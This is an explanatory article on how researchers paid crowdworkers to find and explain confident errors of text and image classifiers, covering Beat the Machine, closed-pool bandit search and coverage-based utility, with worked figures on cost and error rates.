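# Crowdworkers as finders of model failures: how people were used to discover and explain the errors of vision and language models

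## Confident errors and why ordinary testing misses them

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as web pages into hateful and harmless or photographs into cats and dogs. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and the usual test is to run the classifier on more labelled examples from the same source and count the mistakes. The count gives a fair idea of how often the classifier errs on ordinary cases, but it is a poor guide to rare errors, especially those the classifier makes with high confidence. Since 2011, researchers have paid ordinary people recruited online to look for such errors and, later, to describe how and why a model fails. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) began this work by presenting a game-like system for finding these errors.

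Along with its answer a classifier normally returns a confidence, a score between 0 and 1 that it attaches to its own prediction. A page filter that gives a page a 3% chance of being hateful predicts "harmless" with a confidence of 0.97. Whoever examines the model picks a threshold on this score, say 0.9. The formal definition of a confident error comes from Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*. Write M(x) for the label that model M predicts for a case x, y(x) for the true label, c(x) for the confidence and τ for the threshold. Then x is an unknown unknown when

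M(x) ≠ y(x) and c(x) > τ.

The prediction is wrong, and the confidence exceeds the threshold. A known unknown is a wrong prediction with a confidence at or below τ. Here the model's own score warns of the error, and a firm can route the case to a person before any harm follows. (Usage varies a little: some writers call every low-confidence case a known unknown, whether or not the prediction turns out wrong.)

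The definition does not fix the threshold τ, and the same value can give very different error rates for two models. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gives counts for two classifiers, Jev and Laya, on three collections of short texts, with the threshold at 0.8. On one of them, a set of questions called TREC, Jev was wrong on 13 of the 169 cases it scored above the threshold (8%), and Laya was wrong on 65 of 127 (51%).

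Some confident errors also matter more than others. Showing an ad next to a hateful page that a filter wrongly passed can hurt the brand more than losing one placement because the filter blocked a harmless page. Searches for unknown unknowns therefore often cover only a critical class, the predicted label for which a confident error does the most harm (in this case, "harmless").

### The price of random inspection

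The page-filter example comes from Attenberg and colleagues, who considered a firm that rates web pages for advertisers. If a hateful page passes as harmless, the firm will probably never hear of it, whereas a victim of credit-card fraud eventually complains. The firm therefore has to pay people to read pages, and it would like to know how many pages they need to read.

Suppose that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and that the classifier is right on 95% of the hateful pages and 95% of the harmless ones. Take 20,000 pages at random. About 20 of them are hateful, and the classifier catches 19 and misses one. Of the 19,980 harmless pages it wrongly flags 5%, which is 999. To see a single missed hateful page, then, the firm must expect to read about 20,000 pages, and it will meet about 1,000 false alarms on the way. (Attenberg and colleagues print "95% error rate", which must be a slip for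 95% accuracy. A classifier that was wrong 95% of the time would miss a hateful page in roughly every 1,050 pages.)

The firm would have to check 20,000 pages on average to find one missed hateful page, but a random sample of that size has about a 63% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, the firm needs about 60,000 pages. Skipping the pages that the classifier flags doesn't help much, because the classifier passes about 19,000 of the 20,000 as harmless and the missed page is among those. These figures also include misses at any level of confidence. If one miss in four were an unknown unknown, the firm would have to check 80,000 pages on average to find one.

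The assumed rate of hate speech is also generous. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) drew on their work for an advertising-safety company and put the share of objectionable pages between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million, depending on the category. At the lowest rate, the same classifier would miss one objectionable page in every 200 million pages.

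All this assumes that readers notice what they are looking for, but people are worse at spotting rare targets. In two studies in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed a larger share of the targets as targets became scarcer. Pooling several people's answers usually lowered the miss rate, but the pattern remained because rarity pushes everyone's judgement in the same direction. An inspector looking for one page in 20,000 works under these conditions.

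### Why the uncertain cases are the wrong place to look

Instead of inspecting pages at random, people can use the classifier's scores to find and read the pages with the lowest confidence. Researchers call this uncertainty sampling, and it is the best-known method of active learning, the branch of machine learning that decides which cases are worth a human label. With two classes, the usual measure is the margin |p(0) − p(1)|, the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to each class. People label the cases with the smallest margin first, so a page with a confidence of 0.52 (a margin of 0.04) goes to the front of the queue and a page with a confidence of 0.99 (a margin of 0.98) goes to the back.

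Uncertainty sampling works well for its own purpose. Low confidence tends to go with error, so the labellers find plenty of mistakes, and near misses are useful for adjusting the line between the classes. But the mistakes found this way are known unknowns. Every unknown unknown has, by definition, a large margin (above 0.8 when τ is 0.9), so the labellers never see it unless the budget is big enough to label nearly everything.

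Reviewing the most confident predictions first doesn't solve the problem either, because a capable model is almost always right about them. Attenberg and colleagues warn that reviewers may go through millions of samples before finding one error. The confidence score separates easy cases from doubtful ones, but it is little use for telling confident successes from confident failures.

Asking several models instead of one has a similar weakness. Query-by-committee, another standard method, sends people the cases on which a group of models disagree, so it misses any case on which they all make the same mistake. Panels of language models used as judges have the same problem. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) examined items on which at least 80% of the judges had picked the same answer. Most of the methods compared were poor at distinguishing the panel's wrong verdicts from its right ones,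 though the paper's own method did best on all five benchmarks.

### Confident errors come in groups

The case for a more targeted search, rather than just reading more pages, rests on the claim that many unknown unknowns aren't scattered at random. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) explains the mechanism with a small example. Someone trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs, but the training pictures happen to show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. The shape of the nose and the whiskers would also separate the animals, but colour does so perfectly in these pictures, so the classifier may come to rely on colour alone. It would then repeatedly label white dogs as cats with high confidence.

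Ordinary testing would not catch this, because test pictures from the same collection contain no white dogs either. The classifier would look flawless on them, and the errors would appear only when it was used on pictures that differ from its training data.

White dogs are a systematic failure for this classifier, meaning a group of cases that share a describable feature and on which the model errs clearly more often than it does overall. Some papers call this a "blind spot". Not every unknown unknown belongs to such a group. A perfectly calibrated model, whose confidence scores match its success rate, still gets one in twenty predictions wrong at a confidence of 0.95, and those errors may have nothing in common. Besides unrepresentative training data, Bansal and Weld list a classifier too simple for the task as a cause of unknown unknowns.

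Grouping makes a search feasible, because finding one white dog is a reason to look for others. Lakkaraju and colleagues explicitly assume that errors fall into groups and that the recorded features can describe those groups. If nobody recorded colour, finding one white dog doesn't help to find the next, and no method will beat blind search. Han, Dong and Demartini doubt the first assumption. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, they argue that some unknown unknowns are too thinly spread for any method that looks for dense clusters. Experiments are needed to measure how much errors cluster, which probably varies between models.

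### Three things that resemble an unknown unknown

An unfamiliar input is of a kind that the training data did not contain. Han and colleagues trained a model on zebras, birds and trains and then gave it a photograph of an aeroplane. It answered "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. The photograph was both an unfamiliar input and an unknown unknown, but an input can be one without being the other. Had the confidence been 0.4, the aeroplane would have been just as unfamiliar but only a known unknown. An unknown unknown can also belong to a class that the model has learned, as the white dog does. Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs remain a problem. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested image classifiers on pictures from classes outside their training. On a collection of aircraft, a check that relied on the confidence score alone accepted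 388 such pictures with high confidence, and a method that required further evidence rejected 375 of them.

Someone can also deceive a model by altering its input, for example by adding a faint layer of computed noise to a photograph of a cat. A person still sees the same cat, but the classifier gives a different answer with high confidence. This is an unknown unknown by the formula above. However, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, treat such pictures separately because they show what a deliberate attacker can do and reveal less about failures in daily use. Their contest asked for unmanipulated pictures that people can read reliably and models get wrong. Most work with paid finders has the same target.

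The last of the three is a mistake in the label, not in the model. If an annotator marks a harmless news report about racism as hate speech and the classifier predicts "harmless" at 0.98, the test records a confident error even though the classifier was right. Less clear-cut cases are common. The TREC questions have separate labels for definitions and descriptions, and Laya classified definition questions as description questions 49 times. Two careful people could disagree about which label a given question should have. A search for confident errors will therefore also turn up bad labels, and someone has to recheck each case before blaming the model.

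### What people can be paid to do

A person can help by finding a case the model gets wrong, labelling a case someone else has chosen, or explaining a failure. If the model is a filter for hateful pages, a finder might bring in a hateful page that the filter let through. A labeller only says whether a given page is hateful. Someone who explains might note that the filter misses abuse written as a joke.

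Whether people find cases or label them is closely tied to where the cases come from. In a closed-pool search, an algorithm usually chooses cases from a fixed, unlabelled set, and people supply the true labels. If the set contains no white dogs, the search can't reveal that the model fails on them. An open search admits any case that people can find or write, including kinds absent from the data, but the number of errors found this way doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Open search is also easier with text than with images. Anyone can write a sentence, but Han and colleagues point out that producing new pictures, or even finding them on the web, is hard to do at scale.

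Some early evidence suggested that people's time can be better spent finding examples than labelling them. Attenberg and Provost compared the two as ways of getting training data, using six collections of text with between 20 and 200 common cases for every rare one. Classifiers improved much faster with examples found by searching for each class than with examples that active learning had selected for labelling. However, the searchers were simulated by a program that drew cases at random from a pool whose labels it already had. The experiment therefore shows how valuable rare examples are once found, but not how quickly a person with a search engine would find them.

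Most of the people in this research were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. For years the main platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018) describes how requesters posted tasks with a stated price and workers chose which ones to do. Requesters could restrict a task to workers in one country, or to those with a good record, for instance at least 97% of past tasks approved. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, requesters had 30 days to approve or reject the work and could add a bonus for a good job. Amazon also capped the number of tasks each worker could do per day, partly to keep out automated scripts. The platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *FAQs*, 2026). By then its workers had become a less certain source of human judgement. The Next Web's *Amazon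 is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46% of them were using AI models to do the tasks.

Mechanical Turk tasks often paid a few cents each. Prolific, a rival widely used by researchers, requires pay of at least £6 or $8 an hour, based on the median time people take, and recommends at least £9 or $12. In the experiments that Vaughan reviews, higher pay reliably got more work done, while bonuses for quality helped mainly when extra effort could improve the result and the bonus was big enough to notice. Extra effort seems likely to help in finding a model's errors.

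The task also seems to invite cheating. Vaughan recounts an experiment in which 175 workers rolled a die in private and earned 25 cents for every point they reported. Honest reports would average 3.5, but theirs averaged 3.91. In a second version, 232 workers each reported thirty rolls, which made lying easier to detect, and the average fell to 3.57. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the chance of being caught seems to have reduced cheating.

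To catch bad labelling, requesters typically slip in questions whose answers they already have, or give the same case to several workers and combine the replies. Neither method carries over easily to finding model failures, because a finder brings in a case that nobody has seen before. There is no answer key, and no second worker has submitted the same case. A finder who earns a bonus whenever the model is wrong also gains by insisting that it is wrong, so someone else has to judge the case before the requester pays.

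## Beat the Machine: paying people to find a classifier's errors, 2011 to 2015

Beat the Machine was a response to problems with an earlier method, in which the same researchers paid people to find web pages. Advertisers often needed a classifier within days. A drug maker, for instance, wanted no ads on pages about swine flu, and an airline wanted none on pages about crashes. In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a talk on this work, Ipeirotis explains that his group asked workers to search the web for examples of the unwanted pages and then trained a classifier on them. This was quick, but the workers had no incentive to find anything new. After a while they sent in pages much like those already collected, and the classifier stopped improving.

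As with the white dogs, tests on cases from the same collection did not reveal the problem, and the classifier then failed with high confidence on kinds of page that nobody had sent in. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost therefore began paying people to find pages that the classifier would get wrong, rather than hateful pages in general.

### Four versions of the task

In the first version, workers on Mechanical Turk submitted the addresses of web pages that they expected the classifier to misjudge. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses, whatever the result, and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Trusted people labelled the pages, and the system compared their labels with the classifier's. Attenberg and colleagues hired and trained these judges through oDesk, a marketplace for freelancers, partly to make the system harder for workers to game. In the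 experiments, student interns did the judging.

Workers were paid 0.2 cents per submission and a bonus of up to 250 times that amount, so nearly all of their income depended on the judges. The judges took from a few minutes to a few hours to reach a verdict. Until then, workers couldn't tell whether they were playing well or which ideas to drop or pursue.

To speed things up, the researchers ran the classifier on each address as soon as a worker entered it. The worker saw the label and was asked whether it was correct. A worker who thought it was wrong could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into money once the judges agreed.

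This made the game playable, but workers used the feedback to find harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, while the researchers mainly wanted hateful pages that it missed. They did this because both kinds of error earned a bonus and false alarms far outnumber misses (by about 1,000 to one in the earlier sampling example).

Some workers also cheated by submitting random web addresses and insisting every time that the classifier was wrong. This took almost no effort and could be profitable if the judges sometimes made mistakes. For example, if the judges wrongly sided with a cheat on one page in 50, a 50-cent bonus would bring in an average of 1 cent per random page, five times the basic payment.

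The third version split the work into two tasks. In one, workers looked for offensive pages that the classifier would pass as harmless. In the other, they looked for harmless pages that it would flag as offensive. Workers were no longer paid for false alarms in the task for finding missed hate speech, and they found the instructions easier to understand.

The split also prevented one kind of cheating. Before the split, a worker could submit a page that the classifier had rightly flagged as hateful, claim that it was harmless and hope that a judge would agree. In the task for missed hate speech, the system could immediately reject such a page without a judge, because the classifier had flagged it. A worker could still submit a random harmless page and claim that it was hateful, and only a judge could reject that.

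Earlier versions paid workers the same bonus for every error, however confident the classifier had been. In the fourth version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Workers earned the maximum of 1,000 points, worth 50 cents, for an error made at close to 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one made at 75%. They also received a small bonus for some pages that the classifier got right but with little confidence, such as a hateful page to which it gave a 60% chance of being hateful.

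Attenberg and colleagues print no exact formula for the 2011 bonus. They describe the reward as proportional to the size of the model's error, which suggests a rule like this one:

points = 1,000 × |t − s|

Here s is the probability of hate speech according to the classifier, and t is 1 for a hateful page and 0 for a harmless one. By this rule, a hateful page with a score of 3% would earn 970 points (48.5 cents), one with 25% would earn 750 points (37.5 cents), and the page with 60% would earn 400 points (20 cents). Twenty cents is hardly a small bonus, so the real scale may have been steeper.

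How steeply pay rises with confidence affects which errors are worth a worker's time. Under the rule above, an error at full confidence pays only about twice as much as one at just over 50%. A worker who can find low-confidence errors more than twice as fast would earn more by looking only for those.

### More errors, and more confident ones

The researchers tried the system on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers avoid objectionable pages, supplied data and expertise. For comparison, interns inspected a sample stratified by confidence, which was the standard quality check. The researchers drew this sample by dividing the scores from 0 to 1 into bands of equal width and taking the same number of pages at random from each. With ten bands and 1,000 pages, they would take 100 pages with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, even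 if such pages were very rare on the web. A stratified sample therefore contained many more pages the classifier was unsure about than a plain random sample of the same size, and so more errors.

Workers still had the higher success rate. For adult content, the interns found errors in 16% of the pages they inspected, while more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted were errors. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. Ipeirotis puts the error rate among submissions at 10 to 100 times the classifier's base rate. This gap is much larger than the gap with the interns because the base rate refers to ordinary pages, while the interns' pages included extra doubtful ones. If the 10-to-100 range holds for hate speech, the classifier's base error rate was between 0.27% and 2.7%.

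Attenberg and colleagues don't say how many pages these percentages are based on. If each group had 100 pages, the gap of 9 percentage points for adult content would have a standard error of nearly 6 points and could easily be due to chance, while the 18-point gap for hate speech would be very unlikely to be. Pages from the same worker also tend to resemble one another, so 100 submissions carry less information than 100 independently drawn pages.

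The researchers wanted severe errors, so severity is a more interesting comparison than the number of errors. Attenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the interns would have found more errors if the sample had contained more low-confidence pages, but these would have been known unknowns. Among the errors that workers found, 25% were pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors in the stratified sample were near misses. If the 25% applies equally to both classifiers, about one submission in 15 exposed an error made with full confidence.

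### What the success rate measures

A worker could see the classifier's label before deciding whether to submit a page. Someone might try 50 hateful pages, see that the classifier had caught 48 and submit the other two. Both submissions would succeed, although the classifier was right on 96% of the pages tried. The interns had to label every page in their sample, including those the classifier got right. So the workers' 27% isn't comparable with the interns' 9%, and a firm can't use the 27% to estimate how often its classifier misses hate speech.

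Surprisingly, nearly three-quarters of the submissions failed despite this advantage. In the task for missed hate speech, a worker had little reason to submit a page unless the classifier had labelled it harmless, and the submission succeeded if the judges found the page hateful. Most of the failures must therefore have been pages that the judges also found harmless. Some probably came from workers who were cheating, and others from workers with a broader idea of hate speech than the judges had. The success rate depended on how well workers and judges agreed, as well as on the classifier's weaknesses.

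Mistakes by the judges would affect the rate too. Suppose the classifier had labelled every submitted page harmless and the judges mislabelled 5% of pages at random. Of the 27 apparent errors in 100 submissions, about four would then be harmless pages that the classifier had labelled correctly. Attenberg and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that nobody would dispute the true label once it was known, which is more plausible for pornography than for hate speech.

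Error rates can be a misleading way to check the people who supply the labels. Ipeirotis gives an example in which 85% of websites are suitable for everyone and 15% are pornographic. A spammer who calls every site suitable without looking is wrong 15% of the time, while an honest worker who recognises 80% of the sites of each kind is wrong 20% of the time and so looks worse. Honest people with unusual standards can look worse still. In a similar example with four ratings, from "general audience" to "porn", the chief executive of AdSafe was so strict that his error rate was 73%.

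Ipeirotis's solution is to have several people label the same sites and to estimate each person's habits:

1. Take the majority vote on each site as its provisional label.
2. Compare each worker's answers with these labels to estimate how often the worker confuses one rating with another.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to the better workers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

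The estimates can be used to infer a site's correct rating from a worker's answer. The chief executive gave the "parental guidance" rating only to sites that were in fact suitable for a general audience, so each such rating, though wrong, showed that the site belonged in the general-audience category. The spammer's answers carry no information because they are the same for every site.

A single score then measures how much uncertainty remains after a worker answers. If the answer leaves a probability pᵢ for each possible rating i, the expected error is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The spammer's answer leaves all four ratings equally likely (assuming they were equally common to start with), so the expected error is 0.75. A good worker's answer makes one rating 99% likely and another 1%, so the expected error is 0.0198. The quality score is 1 minus the worker's expected error divided by the spammer's,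 which is 0 for the spammer and about 0.97 for the good worker.

Attenberg and colleagues selected and trained the judges for Beat the Machine and kept them separate from the workers whose bonuses the judges decided.

Ipeirotis also tried to discourage spammers in labelling tasks by annoying them. Workers who gave bad answers faced delays and fake loading errors, while those who gave good ones got quick results and more variety. The spammers soon left, apart from 15% who began to do good work. The method had no effect on automated scripts.

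### What an error cost

The table gives a rough estimate of each method's cost, based on these payments. According to Ipeirotis, an intern labelled 200 websites an hour for $15, or 7.5 cents a site. That is the whole cost of stratified sampling. In Beat the Machine, the firm pays an intern to judge each submission and also pays the worker 0.2 cents per page plus a bonus for each error. The table's figures for Beat the Machine are upper limits because they include the full 50 cents for every bonus.

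| Classifier | Cost per error, stratified sampling | Cost per error, Beat the Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | $0.47 | up to $0.81 |
| Hate speech | $0.83 | up to $0.79 |

Beat the Machine was not clearly cheaper on these figures, and may have been considerably more expensive for adult content. Cheaper labels would favour sampling even more. Ipeirotis reports that workers on Mechanical Turk labelled 2,500 sites an hour for $12, or about half a cent each. At that price, finding a hate-speech error with the stratified sample would cost about 5 cents, while the bonus in Beat the Machine could still be 50 cents.

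The comparison changes if the firm only wants severe errors. If the classifier was fully confident in a quarter of the errors found through Beat the Machine, each of these cost at most about $3.15 for hate speech. In the earlier random-inspection example, finding one miss at any level of confidence meant inspecting 20,000 pages, which would cost $1,500 with interns or $96 with workers on Mechanical Turk. The cost for the stratified sample falls somewhere in between, but Attenberg and colleagues don't report what share of its errors were severe, so its cost per severe error can't be calculated.

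These estimates leave out the time workers spent on pages they never submitted. For hate speech, workers earned at most 13.7 cents per submission on average. The paper does not report how many pages a worker had to try before each submission, so it is unclear whether this was decent pay.

### Did the errors belong together?

Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the errors that workers found had anything in common. They took only pages that the classifier had got wrong, which were either offensive pages it had missed or harmless pages it had flagged, and trained a new model to tell the two groups apart. They measured the new model's quality by cross-validation, which means training on part of the pages, testing on the remainder and repeating this with a different part each time. If the errors were unrelated oddities, training on some of them should help little with the others.

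The new model predicted the held-out pages fairly well. A model trained and tested on pages from the stratified sample did less well. Neither model was good at predicting the errors found by the other method. Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the workers had found systematic failures in areas that sampling had not explored.

One such area was pornography in several languages. Ipeirotis mentions it as an example of how workers keep probing a weakness once they have found it. But this habit could also explain the test result. If someone finds a weakness and submits 30 similar pages, a model trained on 25 of them will easily classify the other five correctly. The pages would resemble each other because of how one person searched, and they might be a tiny share of the classifier's errors. Putting all of each worker's pages in either the training set or the test set would help rule this out.

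The way the researchers selected the pages could also have produced the result. For example, a classifier that relies entirely on slurs misses hateful pages that contain none and flags harmless pages that contain several, such as news reports about racism. A new model trained only on these errors can do very well by learning the opposite rule, that pages with slurs are harmless. The opposite rule works on any collection that contains both kinds of error, because the original rule was wrong about every page in it.

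The reversed rule is also easier to learn from severe errors, because the missed pages and the flagged pages then lie far apart on the original classifier's scale, while near misses lie close together around the middle. A new model might therefore do better on the workers' pages than on the sampled ones even if the workers' errors had nothing else in common. This explanation fits the poor results across the two collections less well. However, the workers, unlike the interns, had chosen their pages, so the collections could have differed in many ways besides the classifier's weaknesses.

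The test is therefore consistent with the claim that the failures are systematic, but doesn't establish it. A more direct check would be to collect new pages of a suspected problem type, such as pornography in other languages, and compare the classifier's error rate on them with its overall rate. A collection of only errors can't provide this comparison.

### Using the errors

Ipeirotis reports that his group could not add the errors people found to the training data without making the existing classifier worse. Attenberg and colleagues had warned that this might happen, because training on many extreme cases can distort a model, much as a few outliers can tilt a line fitted to a set of points. But they noted that boosting, which trains a series of models and gives extra weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong, benefits greatly from emphasizing such cases. They left open how best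 to learn from the errors.

A firm can still use the known errors without changing the original classifier. If a second model can learn to recognize pages that resemble those errors, the firm can send them to a person to check. This works only for kinds of error that someone has already found.

Ipeirotis also outlined a bonus scheme to discourage workers from repeatedly submitting the same kind of error. The highest reward would go to a confident error that nobody could have predicted from the earlier ones. A confident error of a familiar kind would earn a medium reward, and a page on which the classifier was already uncertain would earn a low one. The 2011 system rewarded confident errors equally, however common such pages were on the web. He planned to estimate how common each kind of error was by searching the web for pages similar to each new one, and to pay more for the common kinds.

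The three researchers published an article on Beat the Machine in the *Journal of Data and Information Quality* in March 2015. Its abstract, reprinted in Netlib's bibliography of the journal, repeats the main claims of 2011 in almost the same words. It adds that several companies had deployed the system "at an industrial scale" and that firms were changing how they evaluated their models as a result. This goes well beyond the 2011 experiments, which did not necessarily use classifiers that any company had in production. But the abstract doesn't name the companies, give figures on costs or on how many errors they found, or claim that retraining on the errors improved a classifier.

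Aroyo and Paritosh later cited the 2015 article as earlier work for their image contest. Ipeirotis moved on to a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions, which he described in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science. The data already included past cases, so his team asked independent financial analysts to come up with kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet caught or might anticipate. Ordinary crowdworkers could hardly help with this, because inventing a plausible new fraud takes more expertise than recognising a pornographic page, and presumably a second expert is needed to judge whether the invention would count as fraud.

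## Algorithms choose the cases and people supply the labels, 2016 to 2020

Workers in Beat the Machine had to figure out for themselves where a classifier might fail. From 2016, researchers tried giving this task to an algorithm, which picks cases from a fixed pool for a person to label. This closed-pool search is much easier for people, who no longer need a theory about the model's weaknesses. It also removes the main motive for cheating, since a firm can pay the same for every label whether or not the model was wrong.

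In *Discovering Blind Spots of Predictive Models* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues proposed what they believed to be the first such algorithm. The conference version, *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (February 2017), is the paper with the white dogs.

The method needs only the model's label and confidence for each case, not the training data or the model's inner workings, so it would also work on a classifier rented as an online service. The pool consists of the cases that the model assigns to the critical class with a confidence above 0.65. This is a low threshold, because with two classes the confidence can't fall below 0.5. Many "unknown unknowns" in these experiments were therefore errors made with modest confidence. The experiments allowed enough queries to label a fifth of the pool.

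### Sorting the pool into groups

Because the method assumes that errors cluster, it starts by dividing the pool into groups of cases with similar features and similar confidence, which the model has probably treated in the same way:

1. A standard data-mining program lists combinations of features that often occur together in the pool, such as "white fur, floppy ears". Each combination describes a candidate group.
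2. Each candidate gets a weight. The weight is low if the members resemble one another in features and confidence, differ from the members of other candidates, and have a short description.
3. The algorithm repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most ungrouped cases for its weight, until every case is in a group.
4. A case that fits several groups goes to the one whose average member is closest.

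This shortcut doesn't always find the best division, but the total weight of the division it finds is at most about ln N times the minimum for a pool of N cases (roughly seven times for 1,000 cases). The descriptions also let a designer see what the cases in a group full of errors have in common and switch the model off for such cases.

Lakkaraju and colleagues checked whether the errors were concentrated in a few groups by calculating the entropy of their distribution, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of all unknown unknowns in group i. With four groups, the entropy is 0 if one group holds all the errors and 2 if each holds a quarter. Their groups had lower entropy on every dataset than those from k-means, a common clustering method. This comparison is only fair if the methods produce similar numbers of groups, since a single group containing the whole pool would have an entropy of 0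 but wouldn't help locate the errors.

### A bandit decides which group to query

The algorithm must then decide which group to sample next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler has a limited number of coins and a row of machines, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. Always playing the machine with the best record may miss a better one that started badly, but playing all of them equally wastes coins on the poor ones. In the search for errors, each group is a machine, each query is a coin and each error is a payout.

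The payout for querying case x is its utility:

u(x) = 1 − γ × cost(x) if the model was wrong, and −γ × cost(x) if it was right.

The cost lies between 0 and 1 and is weighted by γ, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set to 0.2. Every photograph had a cost of 1, so finding an error earned 0.8 and checking a correct prediction lost 0.2. Longer texts had a higher cost because they take longer to read.

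The algorithm first queries one case from each group. After that it gives every group a score and queries a random case from the group with the highest:

score = average utility so far + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

In this formula, n is the total number of queries and nᵢ is the number in group i. The second term is a bonus that is larger for groups the algorithm has explored less. Suppose group A of the photographs has produced 10 errors in 20 queries, for an average utility of 0.3, and group B has produced one error in four queries, for an average of 0.05. The bonus is 0.56 for A and 1.26 for B, so the algorithm picks B, which scores 1.31 to A's 0.86 despite its lower average. If B's error rate is still 25% after 12 queries, its score drops to 0.81 while A's is 0.89, and the algorithm returns to A.

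This standard formula assumes that a machine's payout rate never changes. But each query removes a case from its group, so a group can run out of errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give older results less weight. A result's weight is the number of cases left in the group now, divided by the number left just after that result. If the algorithm has queried six cases from a group of ten, the first result counts for 4/9. The weights in a group stay the same until the algorithm queries that group again.

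### Tests on planted errors

The experiments covered four collections, and the researchers arranged for the training data to be unrepresentative in each.

| Collection | Size | Critical class | Problem with the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on films | 10,000 sentences | Positive | Groups of negative sentences removed |
| Subjective and objective sentences about films | 10,000 sentences | Objective | Groups of sentences removed in the same way |
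| Amazon reviews | 50,000 reviews | Positive | Electronics only, while the test used books |
| Cats and dogs | 25,000 photographs | Cat | Only black dogs, and no black cats |

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured success by cumulative regret, the utility lost compared with an ideal player who always queries the group with the highest expected utility. Their bandit had less regret than several standard ones on three collections. On the Amazon reviews, one of the standard bandits did slightly better at one setting of its discount rate. The complete method also beat four simpler searches on all the collections. One picked cases at random, and another picked those with the lowest confidence. The other two picked the cases least like the training data, which was information the bandit didn't have. The paper reports these results as graphs of regret, so it is hard to tell how many labels a firm would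 save per error. The theoretical guarantee doesn't help much either, because for a budget of B queries it only puts the regret within a factor of √B log B of the best possible, and that factor is about 46 for 100 queries.

One group of photographs consisted mostly of white chihuahuas, another of white cats and a third of brown dogs. The algorithm soon stopped querying the white cats, which the model had seen in training. It queried the chihuahuas often until it had found all the errors among them, and it kept returning to the brown dogs.

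However, the researchers had removed whole groups of similar cases from three of the training sets, and this kind of bias makes errors cluster. The experiments therefore show that the method can find clustered errors, but they are weaker evidence on whether an ordinary model's errors cluster. The Amazon reviews are better evidence on this, because a firm might well train a classifier on one kind of product and use it on another.

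No one labeled cases for the experiments either. The labels that came with each collection stood in for a person who never makes mistakes. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest asking several crowdworkers about each case to reduce labeling mistakes, which could matter a great deal. If the model is wrong on 5% of a group and workers also mislabel 5% of cases at random, half of the apparent errors will be false, and the bandit may keep returning to the group because of them.

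In a preliminary test, the model improved when the researchers periodically retrained it on the errors they had found. Ipeirotis's group found the opposite with errors from Beat the Machine. This may be because errors from a pool resemble the cases the model will handle in use, while workers in an open search may submit odd or extreme ones.

### Ten errors or one error ten times?

Bansal and Weld argue that counting errors is the wrong way to measure success if the goal is to understand a model's weaknesses. The tenth near-identical error counts as much as the first example of a new kind. A tight cluster of errors counts as much as the same number spread out enough to show how far a weakness extends, and an error on an unusual input counts as much as one in a region where the model will get many queries. The bandit makes the repetition worse because it returns to regions where it has already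 found errors.

They illustrate this with a classifier whose training photographs included no black cats. They made "dog" the critical class, so the errors were cats that the model classified as dogs. The first five errors that an ideal bandit found included several very similar pictures, mostly of striped tabbies near a cage. Nobody had planted this weakness, so the example is also slight evidence that errors can cluster without a researcher causing it.

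Bansal and Weld proposed to reward coverage instead. An error that someone has found "explains" the cases around it, and the utility of a search is the total amount explained:

U = Σ c(x) × max sim(x, q)

The sum is over every case x in the pool, c(x) is the model's confidence in its prediction for x, and the maximum is over the errors q found so far. The similarity sim(x, q) equals e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between the two cases and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. Similarity is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. If the search has found no errors, U is 0.

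Suppose the pool has five photographs of cats, all of which the model classifies as dogs with a confidence of 0.9. A, B and C show tabbies in cages, and D and E show black cats on sofas. Similarity is 0.9 within each set and 0.1 between them. A person has labelled only A, and found the error. The algorithm estimates the chance of an error at 80% for B, because B looks like A, and at 30% for D.

With A alone, the coverage is 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.70. If B is also an error, only B's similarity rises, from 0.9 to 1, and coverage reaches 2.79. If D is the second error instead, it explains itself and E, and coverage reaches 4.23.

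| Next query | Chance of an error | Expected number of new errors | Coverage gained if it is an error | Expected gain in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80% | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| D | 30% | 0.3 | 1.53 | 0.46 |

A search that counts errors picks B, while one that rewards coverage picks D and would still do so unless D's chance of being an error fell below about 5%.

The algorithm that Bansal and Weld built makes this calculation for every unlabelled case, queries the one with the highest expected gain and updates its estimates. It starts with estimates based on the model's confidence and revises them cluster by cluster:

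chance of an error = (λ × starting estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + queries in the cluster)

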